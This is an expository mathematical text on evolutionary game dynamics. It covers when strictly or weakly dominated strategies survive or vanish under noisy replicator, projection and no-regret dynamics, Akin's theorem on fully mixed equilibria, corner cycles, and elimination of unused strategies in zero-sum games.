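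In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, defectors earn 1 + c more than cooperators, where c is the share of cooperators. If σ_C² and σ_D² are the variances for cooperators and defectors, the logarithm of the ratio of cooperators to defectors has the average rate of change

½(σ_D² − σ_C²) − (1 + c)

Imhof proved that cooperators take over with probability 1 if the variance of defectors' growth exceeds that of cooperators' by more than 4, so that half the difference is greater than 2, the largest advantage that defectors can have. If the difference is below 2, the average change always favors defectors, and cooperators die out. If it is between 2 and 4, the average change favors whichever strategy is rare, so both persist.

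The result changes if the shocks affect the payoffs that people observe before they imitate. *Imitation Dynamics with Payoff Shocks* (Mertikopoulos and Viossat, 2014) shows that dominated strategies die out if the noise is low but may survive forever if it is high. With two strategies and independent shocks of equal variance σ², the noise adds σ²(x₁ − x₂) to the average rate of change of ln(x₁/x₂), which favors the more common strategy. If almost everyone plays the dominated strategy, this term favors it by about σ², so it can stay common when σ² exceeds its payoff disadvantage. In the model with shocks to growth, equal variances cancel out.

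Mertikopoulos and Viossat find that if people instead respond to the running total of each strategy's payoffs, dominated strategies die out with probability 1, however large the shocks. Random gains and losses partly offset each other in a running total, while a constant disadvantage keeps adding up.

### A strategy that disappears and returns

In the examples so far, the dominated strategy always has a positive share, but under the projection dynamic it can disappear completely and come back. While every strategy is present, each share changes at a rate equal to the strategy's payoff minus the unweighted average of all the payoffs. The replicator equation would multiply a difference in payoffs by the share, but the projection dynamic does not, so a share can reach zero in finite time. One interpretation is that people feel insecure about strategies that few others use and abandon them more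 readily.

Under the projection dynamic, if strategy i strictly dominates strategy j, the difference in their population shares, xⱼ − xᵢ, falls whenever all strategies are present. *The Projection Dynamic and the Replicator Dynamic* (Sandholm, Dokumacı and Lahkar, 2008) shows that this does not guarantee that j is eliminated. It uses Berger and Hofbauer's version of Rock-Paper-Scissors, where a win earns 2, a loss earns −3, and an added strategy, Twin, earns 0.1 less than Scissors.

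As long as all four strategies are present, Twin's share falls relative to Scissors' at the rate 0.1 and eventually reaches zero. Scissors is also doing badly at that point, so its share keeps falling while Twin's stays at zero, and the difference between the two shrinks. Once Twin would earn more than the average of the other three payoffs, it reappears and grows almost as fast as Scissors. Sandholm and colleagues prove that this cycle repeats forever on a closed path that attracts all nearby paths. Along this path, Twin's share varies between 0 and about 36%.

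### Why having no regret is not enough

Learning algorithms often come with a guarantee about regret instead of a rule for how shares change. But agents with no external regret can keep playing actions that iterated elimination removes, as Nisan and Zerah's pricing example showed. When no agent has external regret, the frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. These are probability distributions over combinations of actions under which no player would gain by committing to one fixed action.

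Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012), in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*, show that such an equilibrium can consist entirely of strictly dominated actions. In their example, two players want to make the same choice, and each option has a copy that costs more. With Left and Right as the options and a fee of 0.3 for the copies, each player earns:

| | Opponent plays Left or Paid Left | Opponent plays Right or Paid Right |
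|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 |
| Paid Left | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Right | 0 | 1 |
| Paid Right | −0.3 | 0.7 |

Suppose that both players choose Paid Left in odd rounds and Paid Right in even rounds. Each earns 0.7 per round. A player who had always chosen Left would have earned 1 in half of the rounds and 0 in the rest, or 0.5 on average, and the same holds for Right. Neither player therefore has any external regret, although both pay an unnecessary fee in every round. The example works for any fee up to 0.5, because each player then still earns at least as much as they would have by always choosing Left or always choosing Right.

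Dominated strategies can survive even when players' average regret falls quickly. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) constructs algorithms whose average regret shrinks in proportion to 1/T over T rounds while every agent plays a strictly dominated strategy in every round. The games include congestion games, in which players share resources that get worse as more players use them. Because the algorithms are designed to produce this outcome, the theorem shows that the regret guarantee allows it but doesn't show that standard algorithms usually behave this way.

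A stricter standard compares what the agent earned with what it would have earned by replacing one action with another every time. In the example, replacing Paid Left with Left would have raised the payoff in each odd round from 0.7 to 1. An agent without this kind of regret, called swap regret, must almost stop playing strictly dominated actions. Piliouras and colleagues also prove that proximal correlated equilibria, recent standards that lie between the two standards, still allow dominated actions.

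Many familiar algorithms avoid dominated actions for reasons beyond their regret guarantee. Regret matching, for example, chooses only among actions that would have earned more than the agent did, when there are any. If the largest regret is ε, any action with positive regret earns within ε of the best action against the opponent's average play. A strictly dominated action earns at least some fixed δ less than the best one, so its regret cannot be positive once ε is below δ. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk use this idea to prove that a class of such rules eliminates strictly dominated strategies.

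*Auctions Between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021) gives a related result for mean-based algorithms, which rarely play an action whose average past payoff is clearly lower than another action's. If two agents use such algorithms and their joint play converges, neither keeps using an action that is weakly dominated against the actions the other keeps using.

In two-player zero-sum games, the absence of external regret is enough to make the players' average strategies a Nash equilibrium. Take a coarse correlated equilibrium in which the row player earns v on average. She has no regret, so no row earns more than v against the column player's average strategy. He has no regret either, so no column holds her below v when she plays her own average strategy. The two averages therefore form a Nash equilibrium, and v is the value of the game. MacQueen (2023), in *A Proof that Coarse Correlated Equilibrium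 Implies Nash Equilibrium*, also proves an approximate version: if each regret is at most ε, the averages are within 2ε of equilibrium.

A Nash equilibrium gives no weight to strictly dominated strategies, so their average frequency tends to zero. This argument does not apply to the coordination example because both players gain from moving in step, which is impossible if one player's gain is the other's loss. *Disc Game Dynamics* (Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues, 2025) emphasizes that the result describes only averages over time, so play at any given moment may not be close to equilibrium.

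### Scoring strategies by logarithms

A model of October 2026 reverses strict dominance without cycles, noise or any change to the replicator equation's update rule. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues change the quantity that determines growth. In their model, strategy i grows according to the following score, summed over the opponent's strategies k, instead of its expected payoff:

Σ aᵢₖ ln yₖ

The idea comes from Bayesian reasoning, in which a hypothesis gains probability if it makes the observed evidence more likely. Each strategy counts as a hypothesis about the opponent, and its payoff against each of the opponent's actions counts as the number of times it predicts that action. The score is the logarithm of the probability of a sequence with those numbers of actions. Every predicted action has a probability below 1, so a strategy that predicts more actions gets a lower score.

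This reverses the effect of payoffs. Strategy i's score minus j's is the sum over k of (aᵢₖ − aⱼₖ) ln yₖ. If i earns more than j against every opposing strategy, the payoff differences are all positive, but the logarithms are all negative in an interior state, so j has the higher score. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that a strategy that strictly dominates all the others dies out from every interior starting state.

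In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperation's score exceeds defection's by −2 ln c − ln(1 − c), where c is the opponent's probability of cooperating. This lead is smallest at c = 2/3, where it is about 1.91, so if both players start at 1% cooperation, they reach 99% within 4.8 units of time. But the model does not favor cooperation as such, because the same reversal leads to mutual defection in the "harmony" game, where cooperation is dominant and best for both players.

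The elimination theorem still applies when stated in terms of the scores, which drive growth, rather than the payoffs. Cooperation's score exceeds defection's by at least a fixed positive amount in every interior state, so defection dies out by the log-ratio argument, even though it dominates in the payoff table.

The reversal also depends on how one calculates the likelihood. The score above uses the likelihood of a particular sequence of actions. If one instead uses the likelihood of the number of times each action occurs, it includes an extra factor for the possible orders. In this prisoner's dilemma, that factor adds about 1.79 to defection's score relative to cooperation's, slightly less than cooperation's lead of 1.91. If every payoff is first raised by 20, which changes nothing under the original score, the factor adds about 1.98. Defection then has the higher score in some states,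 and four new resting points appear.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say the model describes an agent planning against an imagined opponent, and do not argue that people or algorithms should reason this way. They call it an open question whether any multi-agent learning algorithm behaves like this on average.

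## When no fully mixed equilibrium exists

A game with a dominated pure strategy cannot have a fully mixed equilibrium, because the dominated strategy would have to earn as much as the strategy that dominates it, even though the opponents play every option with positive probability. Akin proved a converse in 1980, showing that if a game has no fully mixed equilibrium, some strategy dominates another, at least weakly. But the dominated strategy may be a mixture, so evolution need not eliminate any single pure strategy. Under the replicator equation, every interior path of such a game approaches the boundary of the state space, where at least one strategy is rare, but which strategy is rare can keep changing.

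### Equal payoffs or dominance

Call a state equalizing if every pure strategy earns the same in it, including any strategy that nobody plays. A fully mixed equilibrium is then an equalizing interior state. For every payoff matrix, exactly one of these statements is true:

- Some interior state is equalizing.
- Some mixed strategy p weakly dominates another mixed strategy q.

Either or both of p and q may be pure. The two statements cannot both be true. If p weakly dominates q, then p earns strictly more than q in an interior state, because the opponents sometimes play the strategies against which p does better. But in an equalizing state, p and q earn the same.

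The theorem resembles an earlier result that a pure strategy is weakly dominated exactly when it is not a best reply to any fully mixed strategy. That result concerns one pure strategy at a time, while an equalizing interior state makes all of them best replies at once. Sometimes each pure strategy is a best reply to some interior state, but no single interior state makes them all best replies. In that case no pure strategy is dominated, but some mixture is. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe the theorem as a special case of Weinstein's characterization of which sets of strategies can be best replies together.

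### Arrows that cancel

The harder half of the proof is finding p and q when no interior state is equalizing. The first step is to compare each strategy with the last one, strategy n. For each opposing strategy j, the vector kⱼ lists the advantages of strategies 1 to n − 1 over strategy n, with disadvantages counted as negative. In state x, the average advantages are the weighted sum Σ xⱼkⱼ. A state is equalizing exactly when this sum is zero, so an interior equalizing state exists exactly when the vectors can sum to zero with every weight positive.

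In rock-paper-scissors, with scissors as the last strategy, the arrows are (1, 2) against rock, (−2, −1) against paper and (1, −1) against scissors. They add up to zero, so equal shares are equalizing.

Viossat's three-strategy game has the rows (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (2, 2, 1). Its arrows are (1, −2), (−2, 1) and (−1, −1). Each has a positive component in the direction (−1, −1), so they cannot sum to zero with positive weights.

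Stiemke's lemma is the general version of this observation. If a finite set of arrows cannot cancel with positive weights on all of them, there is a direction in which at least one arrow points forward and none points backward. In symbols, exactly one of the following holds:

- Σ xⱼkⱼ = 0 for some x whose entries are all positive.
- For some vector λ, λ·kⱼ ≥ 0 for every j, and λ·kⱼ > 0 for at least one j.

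The two conditions cannot both hold, because if the weighted arrows cancel, their forward and backward parts in any given direction also cancel. A separation argument like the one behind Pearce's theorem shows that at least one must hold.

Now suppose that no interior state is equalizing, and take the vector λ that the lemma provides. It has one entry for each of the first n − 1 strategies. Give the last strategy the entry λₙ = −(λ₁ + … + λₙ₋₁), so that all n entries add up to zero. Then

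Σ λᵢaᵢⱼ = λ·kⱼ

where the sum on the left covers all n strategies, because subtracting strategy n's payoff from the others is the same as giving it this negative weight.

The entries are not all zero, so some are positive and some negative. Let s be the sum of the positive entries, so the negative entries sum to −s. Dividing the positive entries by s gives a mixed strategy p, and dividing the negative entries by −s gives a mixed strategy q that has no pure strategy in common with p. Against each opposing strategy j, p earns (λ·kⱼ)/s more than q. This difference is never negative and is positive for at least one j, so p weakly dominates q.

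In Viossat's game, λ = (−½, −½) works, and the last entry is 1. Only strategy 3 has a positive entry, so p is strategy 3, and q is the half-and-half mixture of strategies 1 and 2. The gains are ½, ½ and 1, as in the earlier comparison of their payoffs.

### When the dominance is strict

A related result, Gordan's theorem, allows some weights to be zero. Either the arrows can cancel with non-negative weights that are not all zero, or there is a direction in which every arrow points forward. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry on the *Motzkin transposition theorem* lists both results. Splitting the vector from Gordan's theorem in the same way gives a p that earns more than q against every opposing strategy. Therefore, one mixed strategy strictly dominates another exactly when no state, including those on the boundary, is equalizing.

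Each of the following games illustrates one of the three possibilities:

| Game | Equalizing states | Dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | Equal shares | None |
| Rows (0, 0) and (0, −1) | Only the state in which everyone plays strategy 1 | Weak but not strict |
| Prisoner's dilemma, rows (3, 0) and (5, 1) | None | Strict |

The prisoner's dilemma has an equilibrium, in which everyone defects. That state is not equalizing because a cooperator would earn 0 while defectors earn 1.

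In Viossat's game, the only solution to the equal-payoff equations whose entries add up to 1 is z = (1, 1, −1). This is not a state because strategy 3 would have a negative share, but that negative entry makes dominance possible. Let gⱼ be the gain of p over q against strategy j. Since all payoffs are equal at z, Σ gⱼzⱼ must be zero for any p and q. If every zⱼ is positive, nonnegative gains can satisfy this only if they are all zero, so p cannot dominate q. With z = (1, 1, −1), the gains ½, ½ and 1 also satisfy it, since ½ + ½ − 1 = 0.

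Whether an equalizing interior state exists also depends on how payoffs are scaled. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example with payoff rows (0, 2, 1), (2, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1). Every strategy earns 1 when the shares are equal, so no mixed strategy dominates another. If each payoff u is replaced with eᵘ, the half-and-half mixture of the first two strategies earns about 4.19, 4.19 and 2.72, while the third strategy always earns 2.72. The mixture now weakly dominates the third strategy, and the only equalizing state is the one in which everyone plays strategy 3. Rescaling this way keeps the order of the individual payoffs but can change the order of their averages.

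### One condition for each player

The proof doesn't require the two players to have the same strategies, so in a game with distinct roles it applies to each payoff matrix separately. The row player has no dominated strategy, pure or mixed, exactly when some interior state y of the column population equalizes the payoffs of all rows. Likewise, the column player has none exactly when some interior state x of the row population equalizes the payoffs of all columns. Together, such an x and y form a fully mixed equilibrium. If no such equilibrium exists, at least one player has a strategy that is strictly or weakly dominated.

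Nachbar's example with Top, Middle and Bottom shows how narrow the condition can be. Top and Middle earn the same only if the opponents play Left half of the time, in which case both earn 5. Bottom earns the same against either column, so it can match them only if its payoff is exactly 5. The two payoffs considered earlier, 4 and 6, both lead to dominance, in opposite directions.

Equalizing the payoffs of three rows means satisfying two equations, but two columns leave only one share to adjust. In general, equalizing n rows against m columns means satisfying n − 1 equations with m − 1 free shares. If the payoffs are drawn at random, a player with more strategies than her opponent therefore almost always has a strictly dominated strategy, pure or mixed, and games in which the players have different numbers of strategies almost never have a fully mixed equilibrium.

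### Why interior paths approach the boundary

The function used earlier to prove elimination also works here. For a single population, let p weakly dominate q, let gⱼ again be p's gain over q against strategy j, and let

w = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln xᵢ

Under the replicator equation, w changes at the rate p·Ax − q·Ax = Σ gⱼxⱼ. No term in the sum is negative, and in an interior state at least one is positive, so w rises along every interior path.

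An interior path therefore cannot be closed, because w would have to return to its starting value. It also cannot keep returning near an interior state z. A path that starts at z reaches a state z′ with higher w one unit of time later. Any path that passes close enough to z is close to z′ one unit of time later, so w rises above w(z) by at least some fixed amount. Since w never falls, the path cannot come arbitrarily close to z again.

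The limit set of every interior path therefore lies on the boundary, and the smallest share tends to zero. Sigmund credits the rising function to Hofbauer (1981) and notes that it rules out periodic and recurrent paths in the interior.

The argument also holds for two populations, except that the boundary includes every state in which either population is missing a strategy. In the earlier example where D's share approached one third, both D and U survived, but the path still approached the boundary because R disappeared from the other population.

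For a single population, *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) gives a condition under which a weakly dominated pure strategy does die out. Suppose that pure strategy i weakly dominates pure strategy j, and that j does strictly worse than i against i or against j. Then j's share tends to zero on every path where i is present at the start. The ratio of i to j never falls, so i remains common as long as j does, and i's advantage cannot fade during that time.

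The game with rows (0, 0) and (0, −1) meets this condition, because strategy 2 earns less than strategy 1 when the opponent plays strategy 2. The logarithm of the ratio r = x₁/x₂ rises at rate x₂. If the shares start equal, r satisfies r + ln r = t + 1, and strategy 2 still has about 1% of the population at time 100. With a constant disadvantage of 1, its share would have fallen to that level by time 4.6.

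The theorem can save a lot of work in models with four or more strategies. According to Hofbauer and Sigmund, replicator equations with four strategies can have periodic attractors, and simulations also show chaotic ones. Neither is possible in the interior if the equations for equal payoffs have no positive solution. *A Synergy of Institutional Incentives and Networked Structures in Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (2021) applies the theorem to a model with four strategies, two of which have unequal payoffs in every interior state, whatever the parameters. No interior state is therefore at rest, and the paper concludes that the interior contains no limit cycle or chaotic attractor either.

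The theorem also helps determine whether strategies can coexist. A replicator equation is called permanent if, on every interior path, all shares eventually stay above some fixed positive level. Permanence requires a fully mixed equilibrium. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* examines how many "zero-determinant" strategies can coexist in this sense. These strategies for repeated play enforce a linear relation between the two players' long-run payoffs. Part of the question is how many of them can be present together in an interior equilibrium, because without such an equilibrium some mixture of them dominates another.

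Interior paths can approach the boundary even when a fully mixed equilibrium exists. In "bad" rock-paper-scissors, a loss lowers a player's payoff by more than a win raises it. Equal shares of the three strategies are an equilibrium, and no strategy dominates another. Under the replicator equation, every interior path that doesn't start at this equilibrium approaches the boundary.

### Cycles through the corners

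In bad rock-paper-scissors, paths approach a cycle that runs along the edges of the state space. Near the corner where everyone plays rock, paper grows until it takes over. Scissors then replaces paper, rock replaces scissors, and the process repeats. Mathematicians call this a heteroclinic cycle, a loop of resting points with paths leading from each to the next.

Whether the cycle attracts nearby paths depends on how fast shares grow and shrink near the corners. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) explains the test for three strategies, which compares the product of the growth rates of the strategies about to take over with the product of the decline rates of the strategies just replaced. If the growth product is larger, the cycle repels nearby paths, and the population settles at the interior equilibrium. If a win is worth 1 and a loss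 is worth −2, the growth product is 1 and the decline product is 8, so the cycle attracts. Each strategy then makes up most of the population for longer than the one before, and the swings become more extreme.

A three-strategy cycle of this kind cannot occur in a game with dominance. Hofbauer and Sigmund note that every rock-paper-scissors game has an interior equilibrium, whatever the sizes of the wins and losses, and Akin's theorem rules out dominance in any game with such an equilibrium. A corner cycle that keeps all strategies in play despite dominance therefore needs at least four strategies.

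The four-strategy example by Akin and Hofbauer is such a game. The "unfit" in their title, *Recurrence of the Unfit*, are the strategies that make up the dominated mixture, each of which keeps returning. The following game also has this property, and one can check it by hand:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −3 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

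Against the four strategies, the half-and-half mixture of strategies 1 and 3 earns −½, 0, −½ and 0, while that of strategies 2 and 4 earns −1, −½, −1 and −½. The first mixture strictly dominates the second because it earns exactly ½ more against every strategy. The geometric mean √(x₂x₄) is therefore at most a constant times e^(−t/2).

No pure strategy is dominated, because each is the best reply to another: 2 to 1, 3 to 2, 4 to 3 and 1 to 4. If almost everyone plays strategy 1, strategy 2 earns 1 and all others earn 0 or less. Strategy 2 therefore grows, although it is half of the dominated mixture. The other half, strategy 4, earns −3 and shrinks quickly. On average, strategies 2 and 4 still do worse than 1 and 3.

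At each corner, exactly one absent strategy can grow, so a path that starts near the cycle follows it from 1 to 2, 3, 4 and back to 1. Hofbauer and Sigmund's formula for the growth rate of a product of shares shows whether such a path moves closer to the cycle. Near a corner, the growth rate of the product of all four shares is close to the column sum for the strategy played there. The four column sums are −3, −1, −3 and −1, so the product shrinks near every corner, and paths that start close to the cycle approach it.

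The growth rates determine how long the population stays near each corner. Suppose a population has just arrived near corner 1. Strategy 4 is still fairly common, strategy 3 has a share of e^(−6), or about 0.25%, and strategy 2 has a share of e^(−20), or about two in a billion. Strategy 2 grows at rate 1, so it needs about 20 units of time to become common. Meanwhile, strategy 3 shrinks at rate 1 to e^(−26), and strategy 4 shrinks at rate 3 to e^(−60).

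Strategy 3 is next to grow, and it needs about 26 units of time, during which strategy 4 falls further, to e^(−86). Continuing in this way, and ignoring the short transitions between corners, gives these stays:

| Most common strategy | Length of stay | Share of the next strategy when the stay begins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 2 | 26 | 5 × 10⁻¹² |
| 3 | 86 | 4 × 10⁻³⁸ |
| 4 | 112 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁹ |
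| 1 | 370 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶¹ |

Each stay is longer than the one before, by a factor that alternates between about 1.3 and 3.3. Every strategy repeatedly takes over almost the whole population, so none is eliminated. The dominated mixture of strategies 2 and 4 is still eliminated, because at any late time at least one of the two is extremely rare. During the first stay, √(x₂x₄) falls from e^(−10) to e^(−30), because strategy 4 declines faster than strategy 2 grows.

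Some interior paths in this game do not approach the cycle. If strategies 1 and 3 start with equal shares, and so do strategies 2 and 4, both pairs remain equal. Strategies 2 and 4 then die out, leaving an even split between 1 and 3. But this outcome is unstable because strategies 1 and 3 each do better against themselves than against each other, so any small difference between their shares grows. In Akin and Hofbauer's example, by contrast, every interior path approaches the corner cycle.

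### Averages that never settle

The long-run averages don't settle either. In the game above, the shares of all past play for strategies 1 and 3 each keep swinging between about 8% and 62%. The shares for strategies 2 and 4 each swing between about 4% and 46%. From these shares alone, an observer could tell that strategies 2 and 4 are played less often, but would find no sign that either is dying out.

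The quotient rule implies that strategy 2 overtakes strategy 1 when its total payoff has roughly caught up with strategy 1's. At any time, the most common strategy is roughly the one with the highest total payoff so far, which makes it a best reply to the average of all past states. While it stays the most common, this average moves straight towards that strategy's corner.

Under best-reply dynamics, the population itself moves in this way. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that in bad rock-paper-scissors, the averages of replicator paths approach the same triangle that best-reply paths follow. *Shapley Polygons in 4 x 4 Games* (Hahn 2010) studies four-strategy games with best-reply cycles. It finds that the stability of corner cycles under the replicator equation is very strongly connected to the stability of the corresponding polygons under best-reply dynamics.

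For games between separate players, one can draw an arrow from one combination of pure strategies to another whenever a single player would gain by making that switch. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) proves that a class of cycles with no arrows leading out is stable under both best-reply dynamics and the replicator equation. In a single population, a cycle can be unstable even if each corner has only one way out. For example, the corner cycle in rock-paper-scissors repels nearby paths if a win adds more to a player's payoff than a loss subtracts.

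Corner cycles require strategies to recover from extremely small shares. In a population of a million, strategy 2 would probably be absent at the start of the first stay in the table. Strategy 1 would then take over for good, because strategies 3 and 4 both do worse than strategy 1 when it is common. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* notes that, in well-mixed finite populations, the average time until a strategy is lost depends on whether the corner cycle attracts, repels or does neither in the deterministic model.

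When a single-population zero-sum game has no fully mixed equilibrium, some pure strategies die out. Boone and Piliouras (2019), in *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann*, prove that every strategy that is not in the support of any equilibrium vanishes along every interior path.

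## Which strategies vanish in zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, the strategies that no equilibrium uses die out. The share of every other strategy stays above a positive level that depends on the starting state, so no strategy can repeatedly disappear and return the way strategies do in a corner cycle.

In games that are not zero-sum, the only strategy used in equilibrium can die out while the others survive. One example is bad rock-paper-scissors, where a win earns 1 and a loss earns −2, with a fourth strategy that always earns −0.1. The other three strategies earn −1 against the fourth. In a single population, the only equilibrium is for everyone to play the fourth strategy. But if the population starts close enough to the corner cycle of the other three, it approaches that cycle. The most common strategy there earns about 0, so the fourth strategy does worse than average and dies out.

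### Used in equilibrium or strictly worse

In a single-population zero-sum game, a state x is an equilibrium exactly when (Ax)ᵢ ≤ 0 for every pure strategy i, meaning that no strategy earns more than the game's value, 0, against x. Any weighted average of two equilibria is therefore also an equilibrium. Engel and Piliouras (2023), in *A stochastic variant of replicator dynamics in zero-sum games*, use this to show that there is a maximal-support equilibrium, which uses every strategy that any equilibrium uses. The center of the set of equilibria is one example.

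In a general game, an unused strategy can earn as much in equilibrium as the strategies in use. In the earlier game with rows (0, 0) and (0, −1), the only equilibrium is for everyone to play strategy 1, but strategy 2 also earns 0 there. Zero-sum games rule this out in the following sense: if no equilibrium uses a pure strategy, then the strategy earns strictly less than the value against at least one equilibrium. This property is called strict complementarity. Knebel, Weber and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary games of condensates in coupled birth-death processes*, take it from the theory of linear programming. In their version, a single equilibrium c works for all strategies at once:

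- cᵢ > 0 and (Ac)ᵢ = 0 if some equilibrium uses strategy i.
- cᵢ = 0 and (Ac)ᵢ < 0 if none does.

The proof relies on Farkas' lemma, a relative of Stiemke's lemma. It states that if one linear inequality follows from a list of others, then it is a sum of them with non-negative weights. Suppose that strategy k earns exactly 0 against every equilibrium. Then (Ap)ₖ ≥ 0 follows from the inequalities pᵢ ≥ 0 and −(Ap)ᵢ ≥ 0, so there are non-negative weights zᵢ and yᵢ such that, for every p,

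(Ap)ₖ = Σ zᵢpᵢ − Σ yᵢ(Ap)ᵢ

Let u be the vector y with 1 added to its k-th entry. The equation then becomes u·Ap = Σ zᵢpᵢ. Because A is antisymmetric, u·Ap also equals −p·Au, so (Au)ᵢ = −zᵢ ≤ 0 for every i. Dividing u by the sum of its entries therefore gives an equilibrium that uses k.

Every pure strategy thus either belongs to the support of some equilibrium or earns less than 0 against some equilibrium. If we choose one such equilibrium for each strategy and average them, we get c. The average payoff c·Ac is 0 and none of its terms cᵢ(Ac)ᵢ is positive, so every term is 0. Therefore no strategy can both belong to the support of c and earn less than 0 against c.

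Knebel and colleagues write the conditions as two inequalities, Ac ≤ 0 and c − Ac > 0, which standard software can solve quickly even for large games. They consider this more reliable than simulating the replicator equation. In a simulation, a strategy can become extremely rare and then recover, so a small share does not prove that it is dying out.

### Why the unused strategies die out

The proof follows the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the population's state from c:

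D = Σ cᵢ ln(cᵢ/xᵢ)

The sum covers only the strategies that c uses. In a single-population zero-sum game, the replicator equation is xᵢ′ = xᵢ(Ax)ᵢ, so

D′ = −c·Ax = x·Ac = −Σ mᵢxᵢ

where mᵢ = −(Ac)ᵢ is the amount by which strategy i falls short of the value against c. The second step holds because whatever c earns against x, x loses against c. For the strategies in use, mᵢ is 0, so D falls at a rate equal to the sum of the unused strategies' shares, each multiplied by its shortfall.

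Since D starts at a finite value D(0) and cannot become negative, the share of an unused strategy i has a finite total over time:

∫ xᵢ dt ≤ D(0)/mᵢ

This does not yet prove that the share tends to zero, because it might keep rising in ever briefer spikes. But payoffs are bounded, so no share can change faster than some speed M. Climbing from δ/2 to δ therefore takes at least δ/(2M) units of time and adds at least δ²/(4M) to the share's total over time. Since that total is finite, the share can make this climb only finitely often, however small δ is, so it must tend to zero.

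Every strategy that c uses survives. If the share of one of them came arbitrarily close to zero, D would become arbitrarily large, but D never exceeds D(0).

In *Evolutionary dynamics of zero-sum games*, Akin and Losert (1984) first developed these results for a single population. Knebel and colleagues use the argument above to study certain driven quantum systems, in which the distribution of particles over states follows the same equation.

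Knebel and colleagues also work out how fast the unused strategies disappear if c is the only equilibrium. Over any period, the change in ln xᵢ equals the length of the period times strategy i's payoff against the average state. The average state approaches c, so ln xᵢ falls at the average rate mᵢ. They prove that xᵢ stays between two constant multiples of e^(−mᵢt).

The theorem can also be stated in terms of direct contests. The equilibrium c does not lose on average to any pure strategy, and it beats every pure strategy it does not use. A pure strategy therefore vanishes exactly when some mixture beats it on average and does not lose on average to any strategy. Dominance instead compares how two strategies do against every possible opponent.

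### Two players

With separate populations for the two players, let v be the value and let p\* and q\* be the row and column players' equilibrium strategies, chosen to satisfy strict complementarity. Each row that no equilibrium uses then earns less than v against q\*, and each unused column lets p\* earn more than v. If D is the divergence of x from p\* plus that of y from q\*, the two populations' average payoffs cancel, which leaves

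D′ = x·Aq\* − p\*·Ay

The first term is at most v, and the second is at least v. The first minus the second equals minus the sum, over all unused rows and columns, of each one's share times its shortfall. The rest of the proof is the same as for one population. The sum of the two divergences cannot rise, although either one can rise for a while.

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, prove this for a broad class of learning rules that includes the replicator equation. They call a strategy essential if some equilibrium uses it. Biggar and Shames (2024), in *The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games*, credit the replicator case to Piliouras and Shamma (2014).

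Nachbar's game with Top, Middle and Bottom becomes a zero-sum game if the column player pays whatever the row player earns:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 10 | 0 |
| Middle | 0 | 10 |
| Bottom | 6 | 6 |

No pure strategy is dominated for either player. The value of the game is 6, because Bottom guarantees the row player 6 and no row earns more than that against an even mixture of Left and Right. Top and Middle each earn 5 against that mixture, 1 less than the value, so D falls at a rate equal to their combined share, and both strategies vanish.

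Suppose the three rows start with equal shares and 99% of the column population plays Left. Top earns 9.9 and spreads at first. But as Top becomes more common, column players lose more by playing Left, so Right spreads and Top's advantage disappears. D starts at about 2.7, so the combined share of Top and Middle, added up over all time, is at most 2.7. The share of the column population playing Left eventually settles between 40% and 60%. Top would take over if the column population played Left forever despite its losses.

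Boone and Piliouras derive the one-population version of the theorem from the two-player version. If two populations play the same antisymmetric game and start in the same state, their states remain equal, and each population follows the one-population equation.

Biggar and Shames go in the other direction, using a construction that dates back to John von Neumann. They treat each pair of a row i and a column j as one strategy in a larger game. When the pair (i, j) meets the pair (k, l), each side plays the original game once as the row player and once as the column player, so (i, j) earns aᵢₗ − aₖⱼ. The larger game is antisymmetric. If x and y follow the two-population equations, the products xᵢyⱼ follow the one-population equation for the larger game.

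### A strategy that vanishes without being dominated

In the following one-population game, a single pure strategy vanishes although nothing dominates it:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| 4 | −2 | −2 | 2 | 0 |

The first three strategies form a rock-paper-scissors game. Strategy 4 loses 2 to each of strategies 1 and 2, and wins 2 from strategy 3.

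Each pure strategy is the only best reply to some pure or mixed strategy. Strategy 2 is the only best reply to strategy 1, strategy 3 to strategy 2, and strategy 4 to strategy 3. Against an even mixture of strategies 3 and 4, strategy 1 earns 1.5, while strategies 2, 3 and 4 earn 0.5, −1 and 1. So no pure strategy is even weakly dominated, and iterated elimination of pure strategies cannot begin.

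The state with shares (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0) is the only equilibrium. It is an equilibrium because the first three strategies earn 0 against it and strategy 4 earns −2/3. If another equilibrium used strategy 4, this state would earn more than 0 against it, but nothing can earn more than 0 against an equilibrium of this game. Without strategy 4, the game is rock-paper-scissors, where equal shares are the only equilibrium.

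The divergence from this equilibrium falls at the rate (2/3)x₄, so strategy 4 vanishes from every interior start. The same result follows directly from the table. Its first three rows add up to (0, 0, 0, 2), so the logarithm of x₁x₂x₃ rises at the rate 2x₄. This product can never exceed 1/27, its value when the first three shares are each 1/3, so strategy 4 cannot remain common or even keep returning to 1%.

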